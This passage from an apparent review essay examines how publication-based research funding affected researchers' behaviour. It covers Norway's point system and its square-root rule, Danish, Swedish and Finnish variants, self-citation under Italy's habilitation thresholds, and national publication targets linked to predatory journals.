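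Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, replied that the article's evidence contradicted this conclusion. If their reanalysis with Heyman is right that Australian quality rose after the reform, citation impact gives no reason to prefer the Norwegian system, because Norway's impact only stayed level.

The claim about journals is stronger, because Butler's evidence on where Australian papers appeared does not depend on the disputed average. Growth in Australia was fastest in the least cited journals, and Norway had no similar pattern. But besides its different weights, Norway differed from Australia in having divided credit, a list of approved journals and fast-growing research budgets, so national totals can't show that the two levels caused the difference.

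A later comparison with Italy has the same problem. *Unveiling the distinctive traits of a nation's research performance* (2020) found that Italian professors published more than Norwegian ones, but with lower citation impact and in less prestigious journals. The paper suggests that Norway's stronger incentives for quality may partly explain the difference. The 2014 evaluation makes that doubtful, because Norway's citation impact did not rise after the incentives began.

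### The square-root rule

Dividing the credit put medical researchers, who tend to write in large teams, at a disadvantage to humanists, many of whom write alone. The evaluation found that the average humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points as the average professor of medicine, mainly because of how the points were split. Universities with large medical faculties therefore lost money to others for reasons unrelated to how much research they did. The evaluators also worried that divided credit might discourage collaboration, but saw no sign of this in the national figures.

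Sivertsen looked for a compromise in data on 14,441 active researchers and settled on the square root. Suppose that a publication is worth $w$ points and that an institution has $a$ of its $A$ author shares. The institution's points are

$$\text{early rule: } w \times \frac{a}{A} \qquad\qquad \text{later rule: } w \times \sqrt{\frac{a}{A}} \times m$$

Here $m$ is 1.3 if the publication also lists a foreign institution, and 1 otherwise. An author share is one combination of an author and an institution, so an author who names two institutions has two shares. The later rule applied to publications from 2015 and first affected the 2017 budget. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) describes the same steps and finds that the rule fits neither of the paper's two frameworks for classifying counting methods.

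A level-2 article is worth 3 points. If it has two authors, one from each of two Norwegian universities, each university earned 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 points under the early rule and earns 3 × √(1/2) = 2.12 under the later rule, so the total rises from 3 to 4.24. With $n$ equal partners, the total under the later rule is $3\sqrt{n}$. If one of two partners is foreign, the Norwegian university earns 2.12 × 1.3 = 2.76 points for half an article, almost as much as the 3 points for a whole article of its own.

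This again made it possible to gain points by adding authors, which divided credit had prevented. Suppose that two universities each produce one level-2 article alone and earn 3 points. If each adds an author from the other university who did no work, both universities have a half share in two articles and earn 4.24 points, compared with 3 under the early rule. A single author can have the same effect by naming two employers, because the article then earns 2.12 points for each. Because total funding is fixed, these gains reduce the amount that other institutions receive.

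*The new Norwegian incentive system for publication* (2016) objected that institutions benefit from adding authors, and benefit more when the author list is already long. In the example of the two universities, one can raise its points from 2.12 to 2.45 by adding a second author of its own. But the early rule rewarded this more, with a rise from 1.5 to 2. The square root weakened the incentive to add colleagues from the same university and created an incentive to add other institutions.

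These results follow from the formula and don't show that anyone acted on them. Gaming of this kind would also be hard to detect, because Cristin lists more cooperation between institutions and countries among the intended effects. A rise in joint papers could mean that the rule was working or that authors were exploiting it.

### Points for individuals

According to Cristin, another advantage of the square root is that it makes the points harder to apply to individuals. Many departments had done this against the designers' advice. Aagaard and colleagues found that institutions had left each department to work out for itself how to use the points. The national publishing board issued guidelines, and research leaders discussed local use at a large conference in early 2015, but outsiders could not tell autonomous universities how to manage their staff.

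The evaluators warned that such use could damage researchers' job satisfaction and their sense that their work had meaning, even if publication counts looked normal. They thought younger researchers might respond more strongly than established ones.

University College Dublin went further and gave research money directly to individual academics. Ma (2018), in *Responses to Output-Based Research Support Scheme in University College Dublin*, describes the scheme, which began in 2016 and rewarded publications and doctoral students. It kept the Norwegian points for books and articles but raised those for chapters. A level-2 book was worth eight level-2 chapters in Norway but fewer than three in Dublin, where each such chapter earned 3 points. Work with international partners earned 25 percent extra.

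Ma surveyed academic staff in 2017, received 178 replies (a response rate of about 18 percent), and interviewed 18 people. The interviewees welcomed small sums for conferences or books but said that the money did not drive them to publish more. Some were upset that their work was classed as "normal" instead of "prestigious", or was missing from the list. The answers suggest that the ranking affected them more than the money did, although few people answered the survey and people may not admit to chasing points.

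### Denmark: the same points with other rules

Denmark adopted the Norwegian points in 2009 as the Bibliometric Research Indicator (BFI). Norway had wanted to raise its low international output. Schneider writes that Denmark had no comparable goal, and that some of those involved thought the model would merely do the least damage.

The Danes made two changes that altered the incentives. Universities competed for points only within each of four areas: science and technology, health, social sciences, and humanities. This kept money from drifting between fields, a problem Norway later had to correct, but it meant that a point was worth a different amount of money in each area. The Danes also set a minimum share of one tenth for each institution. A university with one of the 200 authors on a level-1 article earned 0.1 points, 20 times the 0.005 it would have earned under strict division.

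The Technical University of Denmark objected that the country was already among the world's best for citation impact and should not pay for volume. It wanted a formula based on citations. Schneider tested this on science and technology publications from 2009 and found that the university would have gained from citations but also gained the most from the existing points. Schneider also found that some ineligible articles had earned points, which suggests that the Danish checks were not thorough enough.

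The Danish indicator, the BFI, decided about 1 percent of universities' core funding in 2010 and 6 percent in 2018. In June 2018, according to a letter from the Danish research ministry (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet), the politician Christine Antorini asked the minister about findings that, in her description, showed the BFI had produced nearly the opposite of more and better research. Her description goes further than the Norwegian evaluation does.

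A political agreement abolished the indicator in December 2021, and Aarhus University's *News from PURE* confirms that all related activities stopped that month. Dalland (2023), in *Fastfrosset indikator* ("Frozen indicator"), reports that parliament froze the indicator, which still determined how 25 percent of the variable core funding was distributed in summer 2023. Universities therefore continued to benefit from old papers but earned nothing for new ones. Bennike and Melchiorsen (2022), in *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University*, report that Aalborg set up a committee to design its own indicator.

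### Sweden: citations instead of points

Sweden also introduced a national formula in 2009, but based it on citations. Sīle and Vanderstraeten (2019), in *Measuring changes in publication patterns in a context of performance-based research funding*, explain that the formula combined the number of a university's papers with their citations, adjusted for differences between fields. The performance-based part of state funding grew from about 10 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2014, and half of that part depended on the formula.

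Such a formula gives authors less reason to produce papers that nobody will cite. But the Swedish formula counted only articles and reviews in Web of Science, so a book or a report to schools earned nothing. The University of Gothenburg therefore used Norwegian points to divide its own money in the social sciences, humanities and education, so its education researchers worked under both systems at once.

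Sīle and Vanderstraeten examined 2,678 of these researchers' publications. Between 2005 and 2014, peer-reviewed articles rose from 40 a year to 137, reports fell from 40 to 10, and the share of work in English rose from 35 to 56 percent. Both formulas favoured these changes, but the rise in articles began in 2007, two years before either formula existed. Publications at level 2 grew about as fast as those at level 1, so researchers did not shift to easier outlets.

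Part of the apparent response came from changes in the lists. Articles in Web of Science rose from 7 to 47, but 60 percent of those from 2014 were in journals that the database added after 2006. Researchers could have kept publishing in the same journals and still appeared to move into indexed ones. Conversely, many of the Swedish book chapters that earned no points in 2013 and 2014 came from one publisher, Studentlitteratur, which was missing from the Norwegian register in exactly those two years.

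### Norway ends the payment

Norway removed publication points from university funding in 2025. Kanalregisteret, the Norwegian register of approved journals and publishers, announced in *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024) that universities would keep reporting their publications and that the points would still count towards funding for hospitals and research institutes. For universities, the points now serve only as statistics, according to Research on Research Institute's *Norway*.

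Objections to the old funding system went beyond gaming. A Norwegian government report on university funding points out that indicators can never cover everything a university should do, and that managers may neglect whatever has no indicator. Using the same measures everywhere may also make institutions too alike.

Officials based the last payment, in 2024, on a three-year average so that one unusual year would not permanently affect a university's grant, according to UHR, the universities' association. As in Denmark, past publications therefore still affect budgets.

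The publishing board also considered which parts of the system to keep. Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget's *Kvalitet i vitenskapelig publisering* (2024) found that reporting publications took 96.4 percent of the resources spent on the system, the register 2.4 percent and the expert committees 1.2 percent. All but one member of the board wanted to keep two levels and suggested considering an increase in the limit for level 2 from 20 to 25 percent. Several institutions feared that universities would report less carefully once funding no longer depended on the reports.

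### The lower level and the fee-charging journals

The design protected the upper level better than the lower one. A journal can organise peer review and attract authors from many institutions while rushing manuscripts through for a fee. Once approved, such a journal earned its authors as many points as any other level-1 journal. Norway carried out a major review of its approved journals, which took effect in August 2023, and Kanalregisteret expanded the criteria for level 1 in March 2025. The register was still taking suggestions for new journals in November 2026.

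Finland, which adopted the Norwegian model in 2015, acted more drastically. In spring 2024 its Publication Forum, a national system in which panels of academics rate journals from 0 to 3, asked researchers about journals with poor quality control. The forum's *Changes to the level ratings of publication channels* reports 180 replies about 139 journals, after which the panels moved 60 journals to level 0. That autumn the forum turned to "grey area" journals, which its *Grey area journals to level 0* describes as journals that charge authors and try to publish as much as possible with the least editorial time.

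In December 2024 Publication Forum decided to move 271 journals from two large open-access publishers, MDPI and Frontiers, to level 0 from the start of 2025. Its *Changes to the classification* (2024) explains that grey area journals from these publishers lost their rating unless a panel had asked to keep them. Only 16 MDPI and 22 Frontiers journals stayed at level 1 on the panels' advice.

MDPI, which published 187 of the 271, objected in *Statement on JUFO's Reclassification of MDPI Journals* (2025) that downgrading so many journals at once suggested a general judgement instead of a fair assessment of each. The objection has some force. SSPH+, a Swiss public health organisation with two journals at Frontiers, asked for a new evaluation, and by May 2025 the forum had restored both to level 1. But a publisher can launch journals faster than volunteer panels can assess them one at a time.

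The Finnish procedure also makes it easier for a journal to enter level 1 than to leave it. According to minutes from Publication Forum (2026), a promotion between the regular reviews takes effect as soon as the panel's chair confirms it, while a demotion has to wait for the panel's spring meeting. A weak journal that enters level 1 can therefore keep its rating for months after panel members notice the problem.

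## Italy from 2010: citation thresholds for professors and the rise in self-citation

Under the Nordic formulas, a university lost a small amount of money when a researcher published little. In Italy from 2012, scientists with too few citations could themselves lose the chance to apply for a professorship, and self-citations counted towards the total.

### From rigged competitions to published numbers

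Italian universities fill professorships through competitions called *concorsi*, which critics have long accused senior professors of fixing for favoured candidates. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) quotes a 2001 remark in *The Lancet* that the word had become known abroad for favouritism and nepotism. Governments repeatedly changed the rules, with modest success. Law 240 of 2010 introduced a national qualification that candidates had to obtain before entering a local competition. It set numerical standards that local professors could not adjust.

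According to Baccini and colleagues, the reform put research evaluation under a central agency, ANVUR, whose tasks included a national research assessment called the VQR. The first round began in 2011 and covered work from 2004 to 2010, and the second began in 2015 and covered 2011 to 2014. ANVUR assessed articles largely with algorithms that used citation data and kept peer review for books and other outputs, whereas British panels read the work they graded. The first VQR seemed to reward universities for adding authors who had contributed nothing, but Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa looked for signs of this practice in an earlier study and found none.

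ANVUR's other main instrument was the National Scientific Habilitation (ASN), which assessed individuals.

### Two medians out of three

The habilitation divided academic subjects into 184 fields. In 109 of them, mostly in science, engineering and medicine, ANVUR used three indicators for the first round in 2012:

- the number of journal articles since 2002
- the number of citations to all of the candidate's work, adjusted for the length of the career
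- a version of the h-index that gives more weight to recent papers.

In the other 75 fields, which included most of the humanities and social sciences, ANVUR counted publications, books, and articles in approved "class A" journals, but not citations.

For each indicator, ANVUR calculated the median among professors who already held the rank a candidate was seeking. A candidate for full professor had to score above the full professors' median on two of the three indicators, with some exceptions in the first round. Many serving professors would not have met this standard. A committee of five then made the final decision.

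Because two of the three indicators depended on citations, a scientist could pass without reaching the median for articles. Suppose a field requires at least 300 citations and an h-index of at least 10, ignoring adjustments for age. A candidate has 290 citations, nine papers with at least 10 citations each, and a tenth with 7. The candidate then writes three new papers, each citing the tenth paper and three of the candidate's other earlier papers. This raises the total to 302 and the h-index to 10, so the candidate meets both thresholds without any new citations from others.

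The university ministry, which ran the procedure, received 59,148 applications in 2012, more than half of them from people already on university staff. The incentive continued after qualification, because local hiring committees had to consider publication and citation metrics when ranking candidates, and full professors had to pass all three thresholds to be eligible for a habilitation committee.

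### Citations that stayed in Italy

To capture citation clubs as well as ordinary self-citation, Baccini and colleagues compared countries by inwardness, the percentage of a country's citations that are country self-citations:

$$I_c = \frac{S_c}{C_c} \times 100$$

Here $S_c$ is the number of country self-citations and $C_c$ is the number of all citations to the country's papers. The measure is closely related to citation impact. If $P_c$ is the country's number of papers, and $C_w$ and $P_w$ are the world's citations and papers, then

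$$\frac{S_c / P_c}{C_w / P_w} \div \frac{C_c / P_c}{C_w / P_w} = \frac{S_c}{C_c}$$

The first fraction is the country's citation impact counting only its self-citations, and the second is its ordinary citation impact. The number of papers cancels out, so a country doesn't raise its inwardness just by publishing more. Large countries still tend to score higher, because their researchers have more domestic work to cite.

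The study used Scopus data on papers published between 2000 and 2016 in the G10, a group of rich countries that has eleven members despite its name. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62 percent, the sixth highest in the group, to 30.73 percent, the second highest. Until 2009 it had grown in parallel with that of Britain, France and Germany. The table gives the increases in percentage points:

| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
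|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Mean of all eleven | 1.24 | 3.98 |

The mean includes Italy. The other ten countries gained an average of 3.55 points after 2008, about 4.7 points less than Italy. If Italy had gained the same amount, its inwardness would have been about 26 percent in 2016. To reach 30.73 percent instead, without losing any citations from abroad, Italian papers would have needed about 7 more country self-citations for every 100 citations they would otherwise have received.

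Inwardness rose in all eleven countries, perhaps partly because authors cite their own new papers before other people discover them. The data date from 2018, when papers from 2016 had had little time to be cited by others. This would have affected every country, so it doesn't explain why inwardness rose more in Italy than in the rest.

Before 2008 Italy resembled the other countries in most fields, but between 2008 and 2016 it had the largest increase in 23 of the 27 fields. The exceptions were physics and astronomy, earth and planetary sciences, nursing, and multidisciplinary research.

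### Timing, collaboration and specialisation

Italy's inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, but the government announced the citation criteria only in 2011 and first applied them in 2012. A similar timing problem weakened the case against the Australian formula, but in Italy the counting method could explain the early start. Baccini and colleagues assigned each citation to the year of the cited paper, so an Italian author who cited their own 2010 paper in 2013 raised Italy's figure for 2010. Authors also had a reason to favour their recent papers, which would count towards the habilitation for longer. The early start could therefore be a response to the rules, but a cause that arose in 2009 or 2010 would fit equally well.

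Baccini and colleagues considered two other explanations. One was international collaboration, which also raises inwardness. Italy's rate of collaboration showed no unusual increase, and in most years it was the lowest of the European countries in the group, which rules out a simple surge in joint papers as the cause.

The study doesn't entirely rule out collaboration as an explanation for the rise, because it measured only the percentage of papers with a foreign co-author. If Italian teams joined larger international projects, that percentage could stay the same while citations from more countries began to count as Italian self-citations. Abramo and colleagues criticise this broad definition of self-citation, which counts every American citation of a paper with Italian and American co-authors as an Italian self-citation. A narrower definition avoids this problem, and a later study compares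 50 countries.

The other explanation was that Italian researchers had begun to specialise. A scientist who works on a narrower topic has fewer of other people's relevant papers to cite, and so cites more of their own. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this, but thought it implausible because researchers in almost every field would have had to narrow their interests just as the rules changed, and only in Italy. But the rules could have encouraged specialisation, in which case some of the additional self-citations would have been scientifically justified.

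Abramo and colleagues add two further objections. The first is that inwardness can rise because foreign researchers cite a country's work less, even if its own researchers behave as before. The second is that the figures include company scientists, who had little interest in the habilitation, and humanities scholars, whose citations did not count towards it. The second objection is weaker than it looks, since including people with no incentive should have made the Italian change smaller. The first is harder to answer with national totals.

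### Individual professors before and after 2012

Several studies have followed individual researchers instead. In one, summarised by Abramo and colleagues, Scarpa, Bianco and Tagliafico (2018) calculated the share of self-citations among citations to 7,151 Italian engineering professors in each year from 2006 to 2016. The share rose conspicuously after the new assessments began and, according to Baccini and colleagues, peaked abnormally in 2013, the year of the second habilitation round. The study covered one discipline and did not adjust for other causes, such as professors having more of their own papers to cite as they age.

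In a better comparison, Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019) studied 866 professors in genetics, psychiatry, and economic and managerial engineering from 2002 to 2014, with applied economics as a control field. Self-citations rose strongly among those with the most to gain: assistant and associate professors, and scientists with relatively few citations. A general change in citing habits would not easily explain this pattern, but three fields are too few to represent Italian science.

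*The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2019), partly funded by ANVUR, covered more subjects. The researchers analysed 35,673 articles by applicants in the 2012 round. After 2012, the average number of self-citations per article rose in 21 of 24 disciplines. The researchers then extended each discipline's earlier trend to 2016 and compared it with the actual figures. In 10 disciplines they found a stronger link to the habilitation. Part of the general rise may have come from longer reference lists, which averaged 44 citations in articles from 2009 to 2016, compared with 39 over the whole period since 1957.

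Self-citations in the arts and humanities rose from 1.66 to 4.33 per article, one of the largest increases. Citation incentives do not easily explain this, because the habilitation did not count citations in these fields. Peroni and colleagues suggest that scholars in these fields may have followed the example of the sciences. But the study had few recent humanities articles, and it classified articles by journal rather than by the author's field, so some may have come from scientists who did face citation thresholds.

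Abramo and colleagues ran the largest study, of 15,037 professors in fields that used citation thresholds. They counted a self-citation only when professors cited their own work, not when a co-author cited the joint paper. A Norwegian study had found a self-citation rate of 11 percent by this definition and 21 percent when citations by co-authors were included. Among the Italian professors, average self-citations per publication rose about 15 percent, from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017.

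To separate a change in behaviour from other causes, they used a model of the form

$$\log \theta_{it} = \beta_1 x_{1it} + \dots + \beta_p x_{pit} + \nu_i$$

where $\theta_{it}$ is the expected number of self-citations per publication by professor $i$ in year $t$. The $x$ terms include whether the year falls after 2012, how many recent papers the professor could cite, the number of co-authors, the presence of foreign ones, and the range of subjects in the professor's work. The term $\nu_i$ captures lasting differences between professors. Self-citation still rose by 9.5 percent after these adjustments.

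The result is also relevant to the two alternative explanations for Italy's inwardness. Foreign colleagues' citations can't inflate this measure, and the model accounts for specialisation, though only through Web of Science's broad subject categories. When the researchers estimated each year separately, they found a notable jump in 2013, the year they expected papers written under the new rules to appear.

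The increase of 9.5 percent was small for the average professor, who at 1.74 self-citations per paper would add one more in every six papers. This figure may understate the response of younger scientists, because the sample included only people who had held a university post in every year since 2001.

Before adjustment for other causes, 41.1 percent of the professors showed no increase in self-citation. The other 58.9 percent were not necessarily gaming the metrics, since individual rates fluctuate and many would have risen anyway. Only 22 of the 14,259 professors had an extreme increase, which is too few to explain the rise in the average, and a rule that punished them would leave most of that rise in place.

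### Who changed most

If the habilitation caused the increase, professors who still needed it should have changed more than those who did not. Abramo and colleagues compared four groups:

| Position after the 2012 round | Self-citation rate before 2013 (full professors = 1) | Change after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors not yet qualified for promotion | 0.884 | +15.0% |
| Full professors | 1.000 | +9.9% |
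| Assistant professors qualified as associates | 1.131 | +4.2% |
| Associate professors qualified as full professors | 1.101 | +3.3% |

The unqualified group did change most. A rough estimate of the habilitation's effect is the growth in that group's rate divided by the growth in a group with less to gain:

$$\frac{1.150}{1.099} = 1.046 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.150}{1.033} = 1.113$$

Academics still seeking the qualification raised their self-citations by an additional 4.6 percent compared with full professors, and by an additional 11.3 percent compared with associate professors who had already qualified.

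Full professors are an imperfect control group because they had to pass citation thresholds to join a habilitation committee and influence who could become a professor in their field. If some of them cited themselves more to qualify, the 4.6 percent figure understates the effect.

The associate professors who had already qualified are even harder to use as a comparison group. They passed in 2012 partly because they had high citation counts, and in the years before 2013 they cited themselves about 25 percent more than the unqualified group. Some probably had unusually good years and would have fallen back to a more normal level under any rules. Others may have started adding self-citations when the government announced the criteria in 2011, which would have raised their starting point. Both effects would make their later increase look small and the 11.3 percent figure too large. On the other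 hand, they still had some incentive to cite themselves, because they had to win a local competition in which committees looked at citations.

The incentive explanation fits newly qualified assistant professors less well. They still needed another qualification to become full professors, yet their self-citations rose by only 4.2 percent. They may have felt less pressure to cite themselves because the next promotion was years away, or their earlier self-citation rates may also have been temporarily high.

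The limits of 4.6 and 11.3 percent are therefore uncertain, but the study provides evidence of a moderate response to the habilitation. It can't separate the effect of the habilitation from that of the VQR, which began at almost the same time and also used citation data.

Abramo and colleagues caution that the additional self-citations may be legitimate. Authors who knew that citations would affect their careers may have taken more care to cite their own relevant work. Even then, their scores would have risen without any improvement in the research.

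### The objection from highly cited scientists

In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) challenged the national findings with a public database of about 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists. They compared 2,303 Italians with scientists from five other countries, using citations received in 2017. For each scientist, they divided self-citations by citations from others. The Italian distribution looked much like those of France, Germany and Japan, and they concluded that self-citation was not a significant problem among Italy's scientific elite.

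D'Antuono and Ciavarella's own table contains a clear exception. In it, 48 of the Italians (2.08 percent) cited themselves at least as often as others cited them. The share was 0.56 percent in Japan, 0.50 in Germany, 0.36 in France, 0.27 in Britain and 0.21 in the United States. The two researchers were unsure whether a difference based on so few people was statistically significant. But at the Japanese rate, one would expect about 13 Italians instead of 48, a gap far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

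These heavy self-citers tended to rank low among the Italians on the list, and D'Antuono and Ciavarella suggested that the national increase came mainly from less cited researchers. The thresholds would explain this, because a scientist among the most cited in the world is usually far above the median for Italian professors and gains nothing from a few more citations. The data on these top scientists therefore limit how far the practice could have spread, but they don't contradict the finding that people near the thresholds changed their behaviour.

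D'Antuono and Ciavarella also credited ANVUR with improving Italian research. The 2017 list included 2,303 Italians, compared with 2,065 on a list based on whole careers, while each of the other five countries had fewer scientists on the 2017 list than on the whole-career list. This is encouraging for Italy but weak evidence that ANVUR caused the improvement, because comparing one recent year with whole careers doesn't show when the improvement began.

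Although they defended the system, they advised evaluation agencies to exclude self-citations, especially when assessing young or less cited researchers. Abramo and colleagues disagreed. They estimated that this would remove about ten legitimate self-citations for every one that the habilitation had added, which would disadvantage honest researchers who publish a great deal in a narrow field. They would rather have editors and referees catch unjustified self-citations.

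Excluding self-citations would hurt honest researchers less than this ratio suggests, because ANVUR could recalculate the medians without them, which would lower everyone's threshold. Only people who cite themselves more than their colleagues do would be worse off. Relying on referees seems less promising, since one additional self-citation in every six papers would rarely look suspicious. Even if self-citations were excluded, authors could still trade citations with colleagues.

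### Several indicators and a committee

In the 2015 Leiden Manifesto, Hicks, Wouters and colleagues set out ten principles for using research metrics. They recommend using several indicators because relying on one invites gaming. Baccini and colleagues argue that Italy shows this advice is insufficient. The habilitation used three indicators and a committee of experts, yet researchers apparently still changed how they cited.

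But the three indicators were fairly similar. A citation to the right paper could raise both the citation total and the h-index, as in the example of the candidate with 290 citations, and these two were enough to pass. Writing more papers raised the third indicator and created more opportunities for self-citation. The Italian case is good evidence against using several measures that the same action can raise. It is much weaker evidence about combining different kinds of measures, such as citations, teaching and a close reading of three papers.

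Careful review by the committee could not remove candidates' incentive to raise their numbers either, because they had to meet the thresholds first. The committee could reject a candidate whose citations looked inflated, but it normally could not qualify an excellent scientist who had missed two of the medians. Baccini and colleagues warn that a system combining indicators with committee review can end up governed by the indicators.

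The medians also rose with the scores of serving professors. Abramo and colleagues point out that if everyone adds the same number of self-citations, the thresholds go up and nobody gains. A researcher who refuses to join in then falls behind without having done worse work, which may be the most serious harm from a small but widespread increase in self-citation.

The thresholds had benefits too. Abramo and D'Angelo found in a 2020 study that far fewer unproductive scholars advanced to professorships after the reform. This was one of the reform's main purposes and might justify a modest rise in self-citation. Abramo and colleagues also cite evidence that citation metrics predict a paper's long-term impact better than peer review does. But the comparison favours metrics if impact means later citations, so it is weak evidence on whether committees should rely on them.

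### The law of July 2026

The Italian government eventually decided to abolish the habilitation, though not mainly because of self-citation. One reason, according to an explanation of the bill published by the Italian parliament, was that pass rates varied greatly between fields and rounds, partly because committees worked differently. The habilitation also ignored teaching, administration and clinical work, which counted in the local competitions.

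The cabinet approved the bill in May 2025 and the Senate passed an amended version that December, according to Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2026). The final text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129* (2026), appeared on 24 July 2026. It replaces the habilitation with minimum requirements for each field and rank, which the minister must set by decree on ANVUR's proposal. In setting them, the minister must consider teaching, research and competitively funded projects, as well as minimum indicators for the quantity, continuity and distribution over time of a candidate's research outputs.

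Candidates will declare that they meet the requirements, and the university's selection committee will check this, since the ministry will not do so in advance. For a professorship, the committee will normally have one member chosen by the university and four drawn by lot from other universities, or two drawn by lot in small fields. It will assess 10 to 15 publications, discuss them with the candidates and set a teaching test. Three years after an appointment, ANVUR will evaluate the person hired, and the result will affect the university's funding.

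*Il ddl università penalizza il merito*, a critique of the bill, called replacing the habilitation with minimum requirements a blow to transparency and merit. Antoniotti (2026) wrote in *Concorsi universitari* that parliament had abolished the habilitation "but only a little". He thinks neither the government's reform nor the opposition's plan for a national competition would solve the old problem of favoured insiders, so he wants universities to recruit new staff from outside and handle promotions separately.

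Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026), in *Reclutamento universitario*, think the reform goes in the right direction but remains mostly bibliometric and bureaucratic. Ciavarella co-wrote the 2019 defence of ANVUR's assessments, but in the new article the two warn that numerical thresholds distort behaviour. They point to John Jumper, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with a fairly small body of publications, and recommend that independent experts read a few works closely. They also want the later evaluation of appointments to carry a guaranteed minimum weight in universities' performance funding, so that a poor appointment costs the university money.

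On 4 November 2026 they reported that the decrees needed to apply the law were late. The old rules remain in force until the minister defines the requirements and the procedure for forming committees. If the new requirements drop citations, candidates will have less reason to cite themselves, but minimums for the quantity and regularity of publications would encourage them to split their work into more papers and publish them steadily. The selection committee's limit of 15 publications would not prevent this, because candidates would have to meet the minimums before the committee compared their work.

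## National publication targets from the 2000s: output that moved into weak and predatory journals

Italy asked candidates for professorships for citations as well as papers. Other governments mostly asked for papers, and accepted any published in an indexed journal. Some set a national target, some set a minimum for each doctoral student or lecturer, and South Africa paid universities for each article. In several of these countries, a noticeable share of the new papers appeared in journals that were predatory or that critics suspected were.

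### The cheapest journal that counts

Ministries that want international research but can't easily judge its quality tend to rely on databases to assess it. *Predatory publishing in Scopus* (Macháček and Srholec, 2021) reports that many institutions and some national evaluation systems treat whatever Scopus lists as scientific. Systems that don't have experts read the papers are the most exposed to predatory journals. Expert review is expensive and hard to organise, so it is rare in the countries that most need it.

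Some weak journals got into the databases. *Predatory journals in Scopus* (2017), a Czech report from IDEA at CERGE-EI, looked for journals that a well-known blacklist later named. Their output in Scopus grew from fewer than 2,000 documents in 2004 (0.1 percent of the total) to nearly 60,000 in 2015 (almost 3 percent).

A doctoral student who needs one indexed paper has an incentive to choose the indexed journal most likely to accept it. Journals that charge a fee for each accepted paper have little reason to reject submissions. Australian authors in the 1990s had a similar incentive to the student's, but online journals funded by authors' fees were not yet common.

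### Kazakhstan and Russia

Kazakhstan's rules for doctorates, first issued in March 2011, require at least seven publications: three in outlets the authorities recommend, three in conference proceedings, and one in an international journal that is indexed in Scopus or has an impact factor in Web of Science.

Savina and Sterligov (2020), in *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level*, measured how much of each country's output went to suspected journals. They counted a journal as suspected if it or its publisher was on the blacklist of Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian, or if Scopus had dropped it over "publication concerns". The table gives percentages of each country's papers, and the figures for 2018 are preliminary:

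| Country | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2.2 | 17.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 | 41.6 | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| Indonesia | 11.1 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 30.4 | 18.2 |
| Russia | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Iran | 12.7 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| United States | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In 2013, almost half of Kazakhstan's papers appeared in suspected predatory journals. In 2014, *Life Science Journal* alone published more than a quarter of the country's papers.

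In May 2012 President Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia's share of the papers in Web of Science should reach 2.44 percent by 2015. A related programme, Project 5-100, supported 21 universities in the hope that five would enter the world's top 100 by 2020. Each of the 21 had to publish more papers in Web of Science or Scopus every year. Savina and Sterligov report that papers in suspected predatory journals first surged at some of these universities and that publishing in such journals then spread.

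They don't claim to have proved that the policies were the cause. But the shares in both countries jumped soon after the new rules, while Iran's share fell and the American share hardly changed. The worldwide growth of weak journals can't explain these differences by itself.

Papers in suspected journals were also only part of the response to the targets, especially in Russia. Russian output in Scopus doubled from 30,801 papers in 2008 to 62,406 in 2017, when suspected journals accounted for only about 2,000. Kazakhstan's output rose from 272 to 2,589 over the same years. Excluding suspected journals, its 2017 figure is about 2,100, at least seven times the 2008 level, although some of those papers may have appeared in equally weak journals that were not yet on any list.

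### Indonesia's rules for academics and students

Indonesia required academics to publish at least one paper every three years in an international or nationally accredited journal. A 2015 regulation also required every doctoral candidate to publish in an international journal.

The share of Indonesian papers in suspected journals doubled between 2013 and 2016, but more than half of that rise came in 2014, before the regulation existed. The regulation may have kept the share high afterwards. It was still 30 percent in 2017, by which time the shares in Kazakhstan and Russia had fallen by more than half. The problem can also arise without a national rule. Savina and Sterligov note that some badly affected countries seem to have no central policy of this kind, but have universities that tie promotion to the number of papers. They cite studies of Nigeria, where suspected journals published 35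 percent of the country's papers in 2010.

### South Africa's subsidy

South Africa pays universities a subsidy for each article in a recognised journal. According to Quartz's *South Africa subsidizes articles in peer review free scam academic journals*, the subsidy was about 100,000 rand ($7,700), roughly seven times what Australia paid in 2000. Some of the suspected predatory journals charged authors about $500.

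Suppose that a selective journal charges nothing and accepts one submission in five, while a weak journal charges $500 and accepts nine in ten. The average value of a submission to the university is

$$0.2 \times 7{,}700 = \$1{,}540 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times (7{,}700 - 500) = \$6{,}480$$

The acceptance rates are invented, and authors can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere, but the fee is clearly too small to discourage anyone.

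Mouton and Valentine (2017), in *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals*, checked the 116,373 papers that universities had submitted for subsidy between 2005 and 2014. Beall's lists included 57 of the journals that published these papers. Mouton and Valentine examined each one for false claims about impact factors, nonexistent or dead editors, and implausible growth. They set aside ten journals for lack of evidence. The other 47 had published 3,906 of the papers, or 3.4 percent. The evidence that the journal was predatory was strong for 2,891 of these papers and weak for the other 1,015.

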